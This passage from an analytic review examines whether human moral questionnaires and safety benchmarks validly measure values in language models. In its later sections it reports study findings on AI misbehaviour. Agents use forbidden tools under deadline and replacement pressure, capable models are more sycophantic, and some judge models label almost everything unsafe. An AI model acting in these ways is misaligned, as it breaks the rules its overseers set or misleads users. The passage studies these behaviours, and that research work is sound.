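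Researchers also disagree about what moral sensitivity is, and Jordan finds three definitions in use. Some researchers count only the recognition of a moral issue, others add an emotional response to it, as Rest did, and others add the importance the person gives it. An emotional response overlaps with motivation, and giving something importance is already part of judging it. Some of the correlation between components may therefore depend on how a test's designers defined sensitivity. Only four of the tests have been checked for stability over time, and only two of those were adequately stable.

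### Judgment, conduct and honesty

If judgment and action are separate, people's moral reasoning should predict their conduct only loosely. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed research on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He found overall support for a link between reasoning and conduct but concluded that it needed qualifying in each area. Jordan cites this review and later work for the estimate that moral judgment explains 10–15% of the variance in behavior, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32 to 0.39.

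That leaves plenty for motivation to explain, but moral identity, the obvious measure of motivation, explains little of it. Moral identity is how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found that it had a correlation of 0.22 with behavior, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

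Judgment and conduct may still be connected despite low figures like these, because a single act is a poor measure of how someone usually behaves, so nothing will predict it very well. The classic evidence comes from Hartshorne and May's work in the 1920s. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, they described tests of children's moral knowledge and didn't assume that the scores would closely match the children's behavior. In separate studies, they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal without apparent risk. For example, children marked their own schoolwork after the researchers had secretly copied their original answers.

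Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another. Correlations between their different honesty tests averaged only a little over 0.2, and they concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalyzed their data in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered*, concentrating on the more reliable tests, and found a modest general factor. He took this to mean that children do differ in overall honesty but don't divide into honest and dishonest types.

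Both conclusions fit the same correlations. If any two tests correlate at $r$, the total scores from two different sets of $k$ such tests will correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If two tests correlate at $r = 0.2$, one explains only 4% of the variance in the other, but the totals from two sets of ten such tests will correlate at 0.71. Hartshorne and May's account is therefore more useful for predicting whether a child will cheat on a particular spelling test, and Burton's for predicting how honest the child will be over the whole year. The general factor doesn't show that one mechanism produces honest behavior, since fear of being caught or pressure to do well at school could also affect many of the tests. The same caution applies to the "dark core" that some personality psychologists propose as the common source of callous and dishonest traits.

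### Separating two inclinations within one answer

Another approach is to estimate two influences on the same person's answers. In Greene's dual-process theory, aversion to harm and concern for outcomes both affect how people respond to moral dilemmas. Patil et al. (2021) stress that the theory treats them as independent, so having more of one doesn't mean having less of the other. But in a standard sacrificial dilemma, every yes counts as utilitarian and every no as deontological (based on a rule or duty), which makes the two influences look like opposites even if they aren't.

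To get around this, Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted a method called process dissociation. They paired each standard, "incongruent" dilemma with a "congruent" one, in which causing the harm doesn't produce a better overall result. For instance, killing one person to save five would be incongruent, and killing one person to spare five a headache would be congruent.

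The model supposes that concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability $U$. When it doesn't, aversion to harm settles it with probability $D$. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, both influences lead to rejecting the harm:

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

In an incongruent dilemma, concern for outcomes leads to accepting the harm, so only aversion to harm can produce a rejection:

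$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$:

$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})$$

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

Suppose Clara rejects harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Her $U$ is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her $D$ is 0.50 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.83. David also rejects harm in 50% of incongruent dilemmas, but in only 60% of congruent ones. His $U$ is 0.10 and his $D$ is 0.56. A study that used only standard, incongruent dilemmas would give them the same score, even though both considerations influence Clara more than David.

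These values depend on several assumptions:

- $U$ and $D$ are the same in both kinds of dilemma.
- Aversion to harm affects the answer only when concern for outcomes hasn't already settled it.
- People see the dilemmas as intended, so that they really do think the harm in a congruent dilemma isn't worth it.
- A person whom neither consideration moves will accept the harm.

The last assumption is questionable, because someone with no strong view might prefer to do nothing. If Clara rejected half of the proposals that neither consideration settled, her $U$ would still be 0.40, but her $D$ would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. The usual equations would wrongly count part of her general reluctance to act as an aversion to harm. The CNI model deals with this by estimating a preference for inaction as a third parameter.

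Process dissociation also can't be tested by how well it fits the data, as most statistical models can. It calculates two unknowns from two rejection rates, so it gives an answer for almost anyone who rejects harm at least as often in congruent dilemmas as in incongruent ones. The evidence that $U$ and $D$ measure different things therefore has to come from changing one without the other. Conway and Gawronski did this in two experiments. A second mental task lowered $U$ but not $D$, and a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised $D$ but not $U$.

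This resembles a double dissociation in healthy people, though like the table of patients and autistic adults, it relies partly on null results. It is also relevant to the psychopathy studies. In Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, people with more psychopathic and Machiavellian traits gave more utilitarian answers because their $D$ was lower, and their $U$ was no higher. They seem to have cared less about doing harm without caring more about the people they could save.

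It is less clear that $U$ measures slow, deliberate reasoning. *Dual processes and moral conflict* presents evidence that people who give deontological answers are intuitively sensitive to outcomes too. The parameters may be better at separating the influences on an answer than at separating fast thinking from slow.

### How many moral foundations do people have?

The division by content is also unsettled. Researchers usually measure moral foundations with the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate how relevant considerations such as someone's suffering are to their moral concerns (relevance items) and how strongly they agree with moral statements (judgment items). In the best-known early study, five factors fitted the answers reasonably well, but the respondents were English-speaking volunteers on a website, about 80% of them American.

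The five factors did much worse in a survey of students in 27 countries, which used a 20-item version. In each of the first nine countries analyzed, including the United States, Germany, India and Kenya, the model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two factors. That is impossible, and it usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support. A revised model ran properly in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine. The short questionnaire, the fixed order of its items and samples of a few hundred may all have contributed. Still, two questionnaires on other subjects did better in the same survey.

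*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD* analyzed answers to the short questionnaire from 30 societies and reached the opposite conclusion. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. However, the study also found that the items' loadings differed between WEIRD societies and the rest, so the questionnaire lacked full measurement invariance, meaning that it did not relate to its latent factors in the same way in both groups. A high sanctity score might therefore mostly reflect religious belief in one country and disgust in another.

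The way a question is put matters too. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed five samples with a total of 464,229 people. Their bifactor model lets each answer depend both on a moral foundation and on whether the item asks about relevance or judgment, and it fitted much better than a model without the item types. To see how this can mislead, take a care item and a sanctity item that are both about relevance. Suppose each has a loading of 0.6 on its foundation and 0.4 on the relevance factor, the two foundations correlate at 0.3, and the relevance factor is unrelated to either. The correlation between the items will be

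$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.27$$

More than half of that comes from the shared format. Wormley and colleagues also found that accounting for item type changes how strongly the foundations correlate with people's attitudes and moral decisions. Nobody yet knows whether the item-type factors reflect something about morality or just how people use the answer scales. Some analyses of the longer questionnaire yield only about three factors, and others split loyalty and sanctity into smaller ones.

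"The human decomposition" therefore refers to several contested models, and anyone claiming that it transfers to language models has to specify which one. The claim also needs a fair human baseline. If five factors can't be recovered from students' answers in Germany or Kenya, failing to recover them from a set of language models is no evidence that the models differ from people.

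## Do human moral questionnaires measure the same things in language models?

Giving a language model a moral questionnaire is easy, but interpreting its score is harder. A researcher pastes in an item such as "It can never be right to kill a human being", adds the answer scale and asks for a number. The model usually returns one, so the researcher can report that it scores, say, 4.1 out of 5 on care. Psychologists have the same difficulty interpreting scores when they take a questionnaire to a new country. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing in language models, draws this comparison and argues that researchers have to test whether a trait means the same thing in models as in people instead of assuming it.

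### Factor analysis and measurement invariance

Factor analysis starts from a table of answers with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and looks for latent factors that would explain the correlations between the columns. To compare average answers as well as correlations, the earlier equation for a score needs an intercept, $\tau_j$:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

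The intercept is the average answer to item $j$ among respondents whose factor score is zero. A questionnaire about five moral foundations has five factors, and each item should load on just one.

In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets every item load on every factor and looks for a small number of factors that reproduce the correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which loadings are zero and checks how well the resulting model matches the data, so the analysis can fail. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most, called the first component, and then further sums uncorrelated with it. Any table whose scores vary has a first component, so finding one proves nothing. Its importance depends on how much of the variance it explains and what it correlates with.

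Even if the five-factor model fits people's answers well, comparing people with language models also requires measurement invariance. Psychologists usually check this in three steps, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What must be the same in people and models | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | Whether the test has the same parts |
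| Metric | The loadings as well | How the factors relate to each other and to behavior |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

The last step matters when, for example, an item about whether suffering is relevant to right and wrong has a loading of 0.8 in both groups but an intercept of 3.0 in people and 3.8 in models. The intercepts could differ because post-training has taught the models to say that suffering matters. A person and a model with the same care score of 0.5 would then answer 3.4 and 4.2 on average. Anyone who compared only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model cares more.

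### What plays the part of a person?

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from each other. With models, it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent, and the choice changes what the factors mean.

A researcher can give a single model the questionnaire hundreds of times and treat each run as a person, since models choose their words partly at random and their answers vary. If the researcher asks each item in a separate conversation, the random variation in one answer is independent of the variation in the others, so the expected correlations between items are zero, whatever values the model has. If the researcher asks all the items in one conversation, correlations can appear, but perhaps only because the model keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

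Researchers can also have one model answer a questionnaire in the role of many different people, or personas. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Serapio-García and colleagues that did this with randomly chosen persona descriptions and found a personality test reliable and valid in 8 of 18 models. However, a model playing a retired soldier may raise its loyalty and authority scores together because it has learned from its training text that soldiers tend to value both. The factors would then look human even if the model had no values of its own. They would also depend on which personas the researcher picked.

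The third option, treating each model as a person, is the closest to human research. It also best suits the question of transfer, because it can show whether models that differ in one moral respect also differ in another. But there aren't many models, and many of them are related. Two models may come from the same company, share most of their pretraining data, or start from the same base model, which makes their answers more like repeated measurements of one person than data from two independent participants.

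Suppose $n$ models come in families of $m$, and members of a family correlate at $\rho_x$ on one test and $\rho_y$ on another. If the two tests are really unrelated, the correlation between them will be about as noisy as it would be in a sample of

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent models. For 50 models in ten families of five, with both correlations at 0.8, this comes to about 14. A correlation between two tests has to reach only 0.28 to be statistically significant among 50 independent models, but it has to reach 0.53 among 14. An analysis that ignores families will therefore find structure too easily.

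### Repeated answers from one model

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared the questionnaire answers of 365 people in the UK with those of three GPT models, each of which answered about 400 times. The two questionnaires measured personality, including some moral traits. One measured honesty-humility, among other traits, and the other covered dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

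GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For example, it answered "not at all like me" to every item about sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items weren't suitable for factor analysis either. On the general personality questionnaire, a confirmatory analysis produced correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. In an exploratory analysis, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing means having less of the trait. A tendency to agree with every item could produce such a factor, because researchers flip the answers to reverse-scored items before analyzing them.

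The models' answers failed at the configural level, so Peereboom and colleagues couldn't test the other two levels. They conclude that questionnaires made for people don't validly measure similar traits in models, and that models may not have these traits at all. The second conclusion goes beyond their evidence. If you filled in the same questionnaire 400 times, you would give nearly the same answers each time, and there would be no reason to expect the small differences to follow the six dimensions on which people differ. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume a model is like a population, and that the analysis wouldn't work if a model is more like an individual. The human data didn't fit the expected structure very well either.

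The study is more convincing about what researchers miss when they look only at total scores. Honesty-humility correlated with psychopathy at −0.57 in people and, more weakly but in the same direction, at −0.24 in GPT-4. Someone who had checked only this correlation would have taken it as evidence that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4, although its answers to individual items showed no sensible structure.

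The other study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* by Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two moral instruments in the same conversation. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about abstract values, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes describe concrete violations, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam. In people, questionnaire scores explain between 17% and 38% of the variance in vignette ratings, depending on the foundation. In the two models, they mostly explained less than 8%, and never much more than 10%. When a foundation's score did predict vignette ratings, it usually predicted ratings for other foundations' violations. Claude's purity score, for instance, predicted its ratings of every kind of violation.

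Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, meaning a conflict between a model's abstract values and its concrete judgments, but their analysis can't show such a conflict. A model could give fairness the top rating in every conversation and also condemn cheating in the strongest terms every time. Its values and judgments would agree completely, yet the questionnaire would explain none of the variance in its vignette ratings, because neither score would vary. The study does show that the variation between conversations didn't carry over from one instrument to the other. This wasn't because the answers were all noise, since GPT-4's answers about any one foundation in the questionnaire agreed with each other about as well as people's do.

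### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, treated each model as a respondent. They gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models from 16 developers, one item per request, and reduced each model's answers on each questionnaire to one score. In a principal component analysis of the standardized scores, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance. If the scores had been unrelated and the models independent, it would have explained about 8% by chance.

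The component correlated at more than 0.9 with scores on questionnaires about empathy, mindfulness, and the need for definite answers, which are quite different traits in people. You could mostly predict a model's scores on two of these questionnaires from its score on the third.

To find out what the component was, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three psychology students to rate items on six properties, without telling them the hypothesis. Two properties had clear independent links to how an item correlated with the component: how much the item concerns a person's inner life (standardized coefficient 0.23) and how good agreeing with it makes someone look (−0.41). For example, models at one end of the component tend to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset, and models at the other end tend not to. The researchers call this component the Pinocchio dimension.

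The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed much less, and the variance of the typical item fell by about 61%. The researchers next scored each model on its original answers, giving more weight to the items where disagreement had dropped most. This score correlated at 0.86 with the component, which suggests that the models agree fairly well about what people are like and differ more in what they will claim about themselves. The explanation is still incomplete, because the six rated properties together account for only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component.

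The result is limited as evidence about moral components because most of the questionnaires cover other subjects, such as anxiety, inner speech and romantic attachment. Only the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has morality in its name, although the scales for authoritarianism, sexism and general values cover closely related subjects. The main analysis also used one summary score per questionnaire, so the five moral foundations could not appear as separate factors. The researchers had earlier analyzed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire alone, and their procedure selected two factors, but only 34 models had answered all of its items, which is far too few to identify five.

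The summary scores may also exaggerate the component. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each item by how the models' answers varied rather than by the questionnaires' own scoring rules, so any habit that affects many answers at once will tend to dominate the summary. Standard scores, which add up the care items separately and reverse the items that need reversing, might be less affected by such a habit. The study also didn't give the 45 questionnaires to people, so we can't say whether the first component would be much smaller in a human sample.

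Even so, the link to social desirability makes it hard to take moral scores at face value. Ye and colleagues review other evidence that models give socially desirable answers. On personality tests, for instance, models overstate their extraversion and understate their neuroticism. Some express less respectable values, such as the pursuit of pleasure, only when asked indirectly.

People also give respectable answers, usually to make a good impression. In models, post-training may have rewarded such answers directly. This makes the third hypothesis, that models have a single overall moral factor, hard to test with questionnaires. A model with good character and a model that has only learned to give respectable answers will both answer that they care about suffering and disapprove of cheating. If models differ in how thoroughly they have learned to give such answers, their scores on many moral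 scales will rise and fall together, even if that learning doesn't improve their behavior.

### Moral scales across models

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from six companies on the vignettes. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that ratings of care and fairness should correlate with each other, as should ratings of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Loyalty, authority and sanctity did correlate strongly, but care and fairness didn't. Care also correlated strongly with authority and sanctity, which the theory doesn't predict. Kirgis suggests this is because all the companies are especially anxious to prevent toxic output. Another possible explanation is that some models rate everything as more wrong than others do, though this would also have raised the correlation between care and fairness.

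Kirgis then used principal component analysis to place the models on a chart, with an arrow for each foundation. The models differed along the horizontal axis mainly in how they rated loyalty violations. The vertical axis contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. Kirgis concludes that the theory has explanatory power for models, but the chart is weak evidence for this. Each arrow is an average over the vignettes that the theory assigns to one foundation, so the chart would have a loyalty arrow even if the loyalty vignettes had nothing in common. Kirgis also doesn't report how much variance the two components explain. The sample is small, since the paper lists 21 models and its appendix describes only 16 sets of answers. It is effectively even smaller because models from the same company sat close together on the chart.

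The study claims that larger and more capable models differ more from the average American, mostly because they rate disloyalty and disobedience as less serious. This may well describe the ratings accurately, but concluding that these models value loyalty less requires scalar invariance, which nobody has shown. One vignette describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. He is being disloyal, but he may also be telling the truth. As Kirgis points out, developers train their models to be honest, so a model might judge him less harshly because it values honesty rather than because it cares little for loyalty.

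Jung and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores are reliable in models and whether they predict behavior. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a sexism scale and a scale of racism against Black people. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. When they reversed only the order of the answer options, many models changed their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism scale, close to the rate expected from picking among the six options at random.

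Scores on the three questionnaires correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Sexism scores correlated positively with racism scores (0.47), as did concern for authority with benevolent sexism (0.43), while concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that the scales relate to each other as theory predicts, but it isn't strong evidence. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant on a two-sided test, and none of these does. A general tendency to give respectable answers could also produce these correlations, since a model with that tendency would reject both sexist and racist statements and endorse fairness.

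The behavioral tests were closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked the models to write reference letters for men and women and counted the stereotyped words. They also asked the models to recommend neighborhoods to white and Black people who were moving, and to give advice about everyday dilemmas. If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher sexism scores should write more sexist letters, but the correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral foundations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

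As with Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, we shouldn't expect a single task to correlate highly with anything, and counting stereotyped words is a rough way to measure sexism. These limitations would explain correlations near zero, but not negative ones. In the racism test, larger models within a family tended to score better on the questionnaire and behave worse on the task. Jung and colleagues plausibly suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

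This result could mean that the model judges correctly but fails to act on its judgment, as people sometimes do, which would be a dissociation between two of Rest's components. It could also mean that the questionnaire measured only whether the model recognizes a loaded statement, not its judgment. Researchers need a valid measure of each ability before they can claim a dissociation between them.

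### The defense from shared language

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, present software for giving human questionnaires to models. They argue that these questionnaires suit models because people and models have both learned to navigate "the same linguistic and conceptual space". On this view, it doesn't matter that a model works differently inside, just as a bird and an airplane fly by different means but both obey aerodynamics. If people's and models' answers have similar averages, spreads and correlations, they hold, a questionnaire that psychologists validated on people can also measure models.

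This argument is partly right. Models learned from human text what "fair" and "loyal" mean, and there is little reason to think they misunderstand the items. But factor analysis describes how respondents differ, and respondents who understand an item the same way can still answer differently for different reasons. A person might disagree with "my emotions feel overwhelming" because they are calm, whereas a model might disagree because its developer trained it not to claim emotions. The argument also depends on the models' correlations resembling the human ones, and the item-level evidence for that is poor. As for the airplane, counting wingbeats can show how hard a bird is working, but not how hard a plane is.

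Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also reply to the complaint that a model's answers change with the wording. People change their answers too, for example when they are applying for a job. Psychologists deal with this by asking about the same thing in several ways and averaging the answers, and the same method should reveal a model's underlying tendency. The results of Plisiecki and colleagues support this well. When they gave models the same item twice, the answers matched only 70.5% of the time. But when they averaged over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' averages on the two occasions correlated at 0.915.

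So models do have stable tendencies, but a stable tendency needn't be the trait that the questionnaire names. Suppose a model's answer to each item is the sum of its real concern for fairness $f$, a habit of giving respectable answers $b$, and random noise $e_j$. The average of $k$ answers is

$$\bar{x} = f + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

With more items, the noise shrinks toward zero but $b$ stays the same size. Reverse-scored items can cancel out a habit of agreeing with everything, but they don't remove $b$, because giving respectable answers means agreeing with "fairness matters" and disagreeing with "fairness is overrated". Averaging thus gives a more precise estimate of $f + b$ but can't separate $f$ from $b$.

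The other attraction of human questionnaires is the research behind them. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, who focus on authoritarianism, point out that researchers have spent decades finding out what high scores predict in people, from prejudice to support for harsh sentences. They suggest that this work can help us interpret a model's score. This requires the links between scores and behavior to carry over to models, and in the tests by Jung and colleagues they mostly didn't. Those tests covered only three questionnaires, none of which measured authoritarianism, with one kind of task for each. An authoritarianism score might still predict, say, how a model drafts a policy on protests.

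A more cautious defense is to treat a model's score only as a summary of its responses. Ye and colleagues take this view, and use words like "personality" for patterns in a model's output without claiming a psychological state behind them. This avoids the charge of treating models as people. But a summary of questionnaire answers is useful mainly if it helps predict answers elsewhere, so the poor prediction of behavior counts against this defense too.

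Human questionnaires may work better for testing what models have learned about how people with particular values think. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos have models answer as a progressive activist or a social conservative, partly for this purpose. Shared language is a good reason to expect this to work, and researchers can check the results by giving the same questionnaire to real activists and conservatives. A model that did well would show that it knows how other people's values fit together, but it could know this without holding any of those values.

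## Is moral performance in language models only general capability?

Answers to moral questionnaires reflect both a model's values and its habit of giving respectable answers. Tests that have right answers, or that record what a model does, avoid part of this problem, but almost every moral test also measures other abilities. In one story, Grace puts powder in her friend's coffee. To judge whether she wronged her friend, a model has to follow the story, keep track of what Grace believed about the powder, and know what poison does. A model that reads poorly will fail this test even if its values are good.

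The second of the four hypotheses about language models, which we call the reduction claim, is that these general skills fully explain how models perform on moral tests. It predicts that once we know how capable a model is, its score on one moral test won't help us predict its score on another.

### Extracting a capability factor

Researchers often approach this question with a method from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, and Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks make this possible. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability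 score. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated its Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, with the capability score across the models.

ETHICS, a benchmark on recognizing moral considerations in everyday situations, correlated with capability at 0.82, almost as strongly as a typical capability benchmark. The capability component explains 70.8% of the variance in 12 capability benchmarks, so its typical correlation with each of them is about $\sqrt{0.708} = 0.84$.

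Tests of behavior gave different results. MACHIAVELLI measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games, and its main score correlated with capability at −0.50. Sycophancy is the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, and resistance to it correlated with capability at −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues call these correlations low, but they are low only in the sense of being negative. In magnitude, the sycophancy correlation was about as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks (0.675).

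A similar contrast appeared within a single bias benchmark, BBQ. Scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on questions the text answers, such as who committed a crime, but at −0.37 on questions where the text is ambiguous and the model should avoid falling back on a stereotype.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability, while tests of propensity (what a model tends to do) may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark. The warning is sensible because this part of their study used only one knowledge benchmark and two propensity benchmarks, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

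### Removing capability from a correlation

A high correlation between a moral test and capability doesn't by itself establish the reduction claim, because two moral tests could still share something else. Partial correlation estimates how strongly they would correlate among equally capable models. If the tests $x$ and $y$ correlate at $r_{xy}$, and they correlate with capability $c$ at $r_{xc}$ and $r_{yc}$, the partial correlation is

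$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Suppose that a test of moral sensitivity and a test of moral judgment correlate at 0.60, and that each correlates at 0.75 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the remainder is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.5625}{1 - 0.5625} = 0.09$$

General capability accounts for almost all of the 0.60 correlation between the two tests, so a researcher who saw only that correlation might mistake it for evidence of a moral factor. If the tests had correlated with each other at 0.75, as each does with capability, their correlation after controlling for capability would have been 0.43. That would cast serious doubt on the claim that moral performance is only general capability.

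An imperfect measure of capability can make moral performance look partly separate from capability when it isn't. Suppose two moral tests depend only on capability and each correlates with it at 0.80, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the researcher's capability benchmark correlates with true capability at 0.85, it correlates with each moral test at only 0.68. Controlling for the benchmark then leaves a partial correlation of 0.33 between the moral tests, which the researcher mistakes for a distinct moral factor.

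Researchers often control for general capability with MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, but this control may not adequately account for reasoning ability. Paquin (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to the exam's 14,042 questions and concluded that the total score mainly reflects factual retrieval rather than reasoning. Two moral tests that both require careful reasoning could therefore stay correlated after a researcher controls for MMLU.

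Controlling for MMLU scores can also overcorrect, removing some moral ability along with general ability, because the exam contains moral questions. According to *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), researchers have widely adopted its Moral Scenarios subset as a standalone test of moral decision-making. The control would also remove too much if the developers who spent most on capability also spent most on moral training, because a model's capability score would then partly reflect its moral training.

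### Judging other agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests a model's judgment by having it label each of 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe.

The link with capability depended on how the labels were scored. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of safe records it clears, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records cleared, correlated at 0.16.

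A model's labels depend on both how well it can tell safe records from unsafe ones and how readily it calls a record unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled only 4% of the safe records. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it caught practically all the unsafe ones, but only because it called nearly everything unsafe. Amazon's Nova Lite correctly labeled 94% of the safe records and about 64% of the unsafe ones. Capability seems to improve a model's ability to tell the records apart, but its readiness to call them unsafe varies for other reasons, so even a test of judgment partly measures that readiness.

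R-Judge's official score, F1, obscures this. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The study also gives reason to distrust dissociations found in small samples. Wang and colleagues compared specificity on R-Judge with scores on AgentHarm, which gives a model harmful tasks to carry out as an agent and scores it higher the less it completes. Across 18 models the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02), but among the first seven the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models that behaved cautiously were also too suspicious of others. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the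 draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

### Acting against a known rule

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep capability out of the test rather than subtract it afterwards. Each of its 5,874 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do, but it needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure on it, for example with a deadline or a threat to replace it. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool.

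Scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is largely unrelated to propensity. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a substantial correlation in either direction is possible. LMArena ratings also measure what users like, and correlated with capability at only 0.62 in the study by Ren and colleagues.

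Comparisons within a model family are less precise but avoid some differences between developers. Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (55.4% against 66.5%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% against 68.0%). If capability had a simple effect on use of the tool, the difference should have been in the same direction in both families.

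When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. If a person said this and used the tool anyway, we would call it intact moral judgment with a failure of motivation or character. But the instructions had already said that the tool was forbidden, so a model could answer correctly just by reading them. Some models may not have fully connected the warning with the tool. When the researchers gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warning in place, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The model could be indifferent to harm that isn't obvious from the name, or it could have failed to understand that the warning still applied, which would make capability part of the explanation.

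### Noticing a problem without being asked

The most relevant test of what Rest called sensitivity is *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), with local taboos and legal risks hidden inside ordinary requests in ten countries. In one Turkish scenario, someone asks for help with a larger task that involves throwing away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. The model scores if it mentions the problem. Many of the items concern etiquette more than morality, but the model, like Rest's nurse, has to notice something that nobody has pointed out.

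Ten leading models recognized 83.2% of the problems in short, direct questions and 49.9% when the same problems appeared as details in larger requests. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored almost the same on the direct questions (84.9% and 83.9%) but very differently on the larger requests (64.4% and 25.4%). This looks like a gap between knowing a norm and noticing a violation of it. However, as Choi and colleagues point out, the larger requests were also longer and framed differently. Some of the gap may therefore come from general difficulty with long prompts.

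To check the role of capability, they gave each model a multilingual version of MMLU in all ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU scores correlated at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity. They correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers then removed the average for each model and each language. If $x_{ml}$ is the score of model $m$ in language $l$, the adjusted score is

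$$x_{ml} - \bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_l + \bar{x}$$

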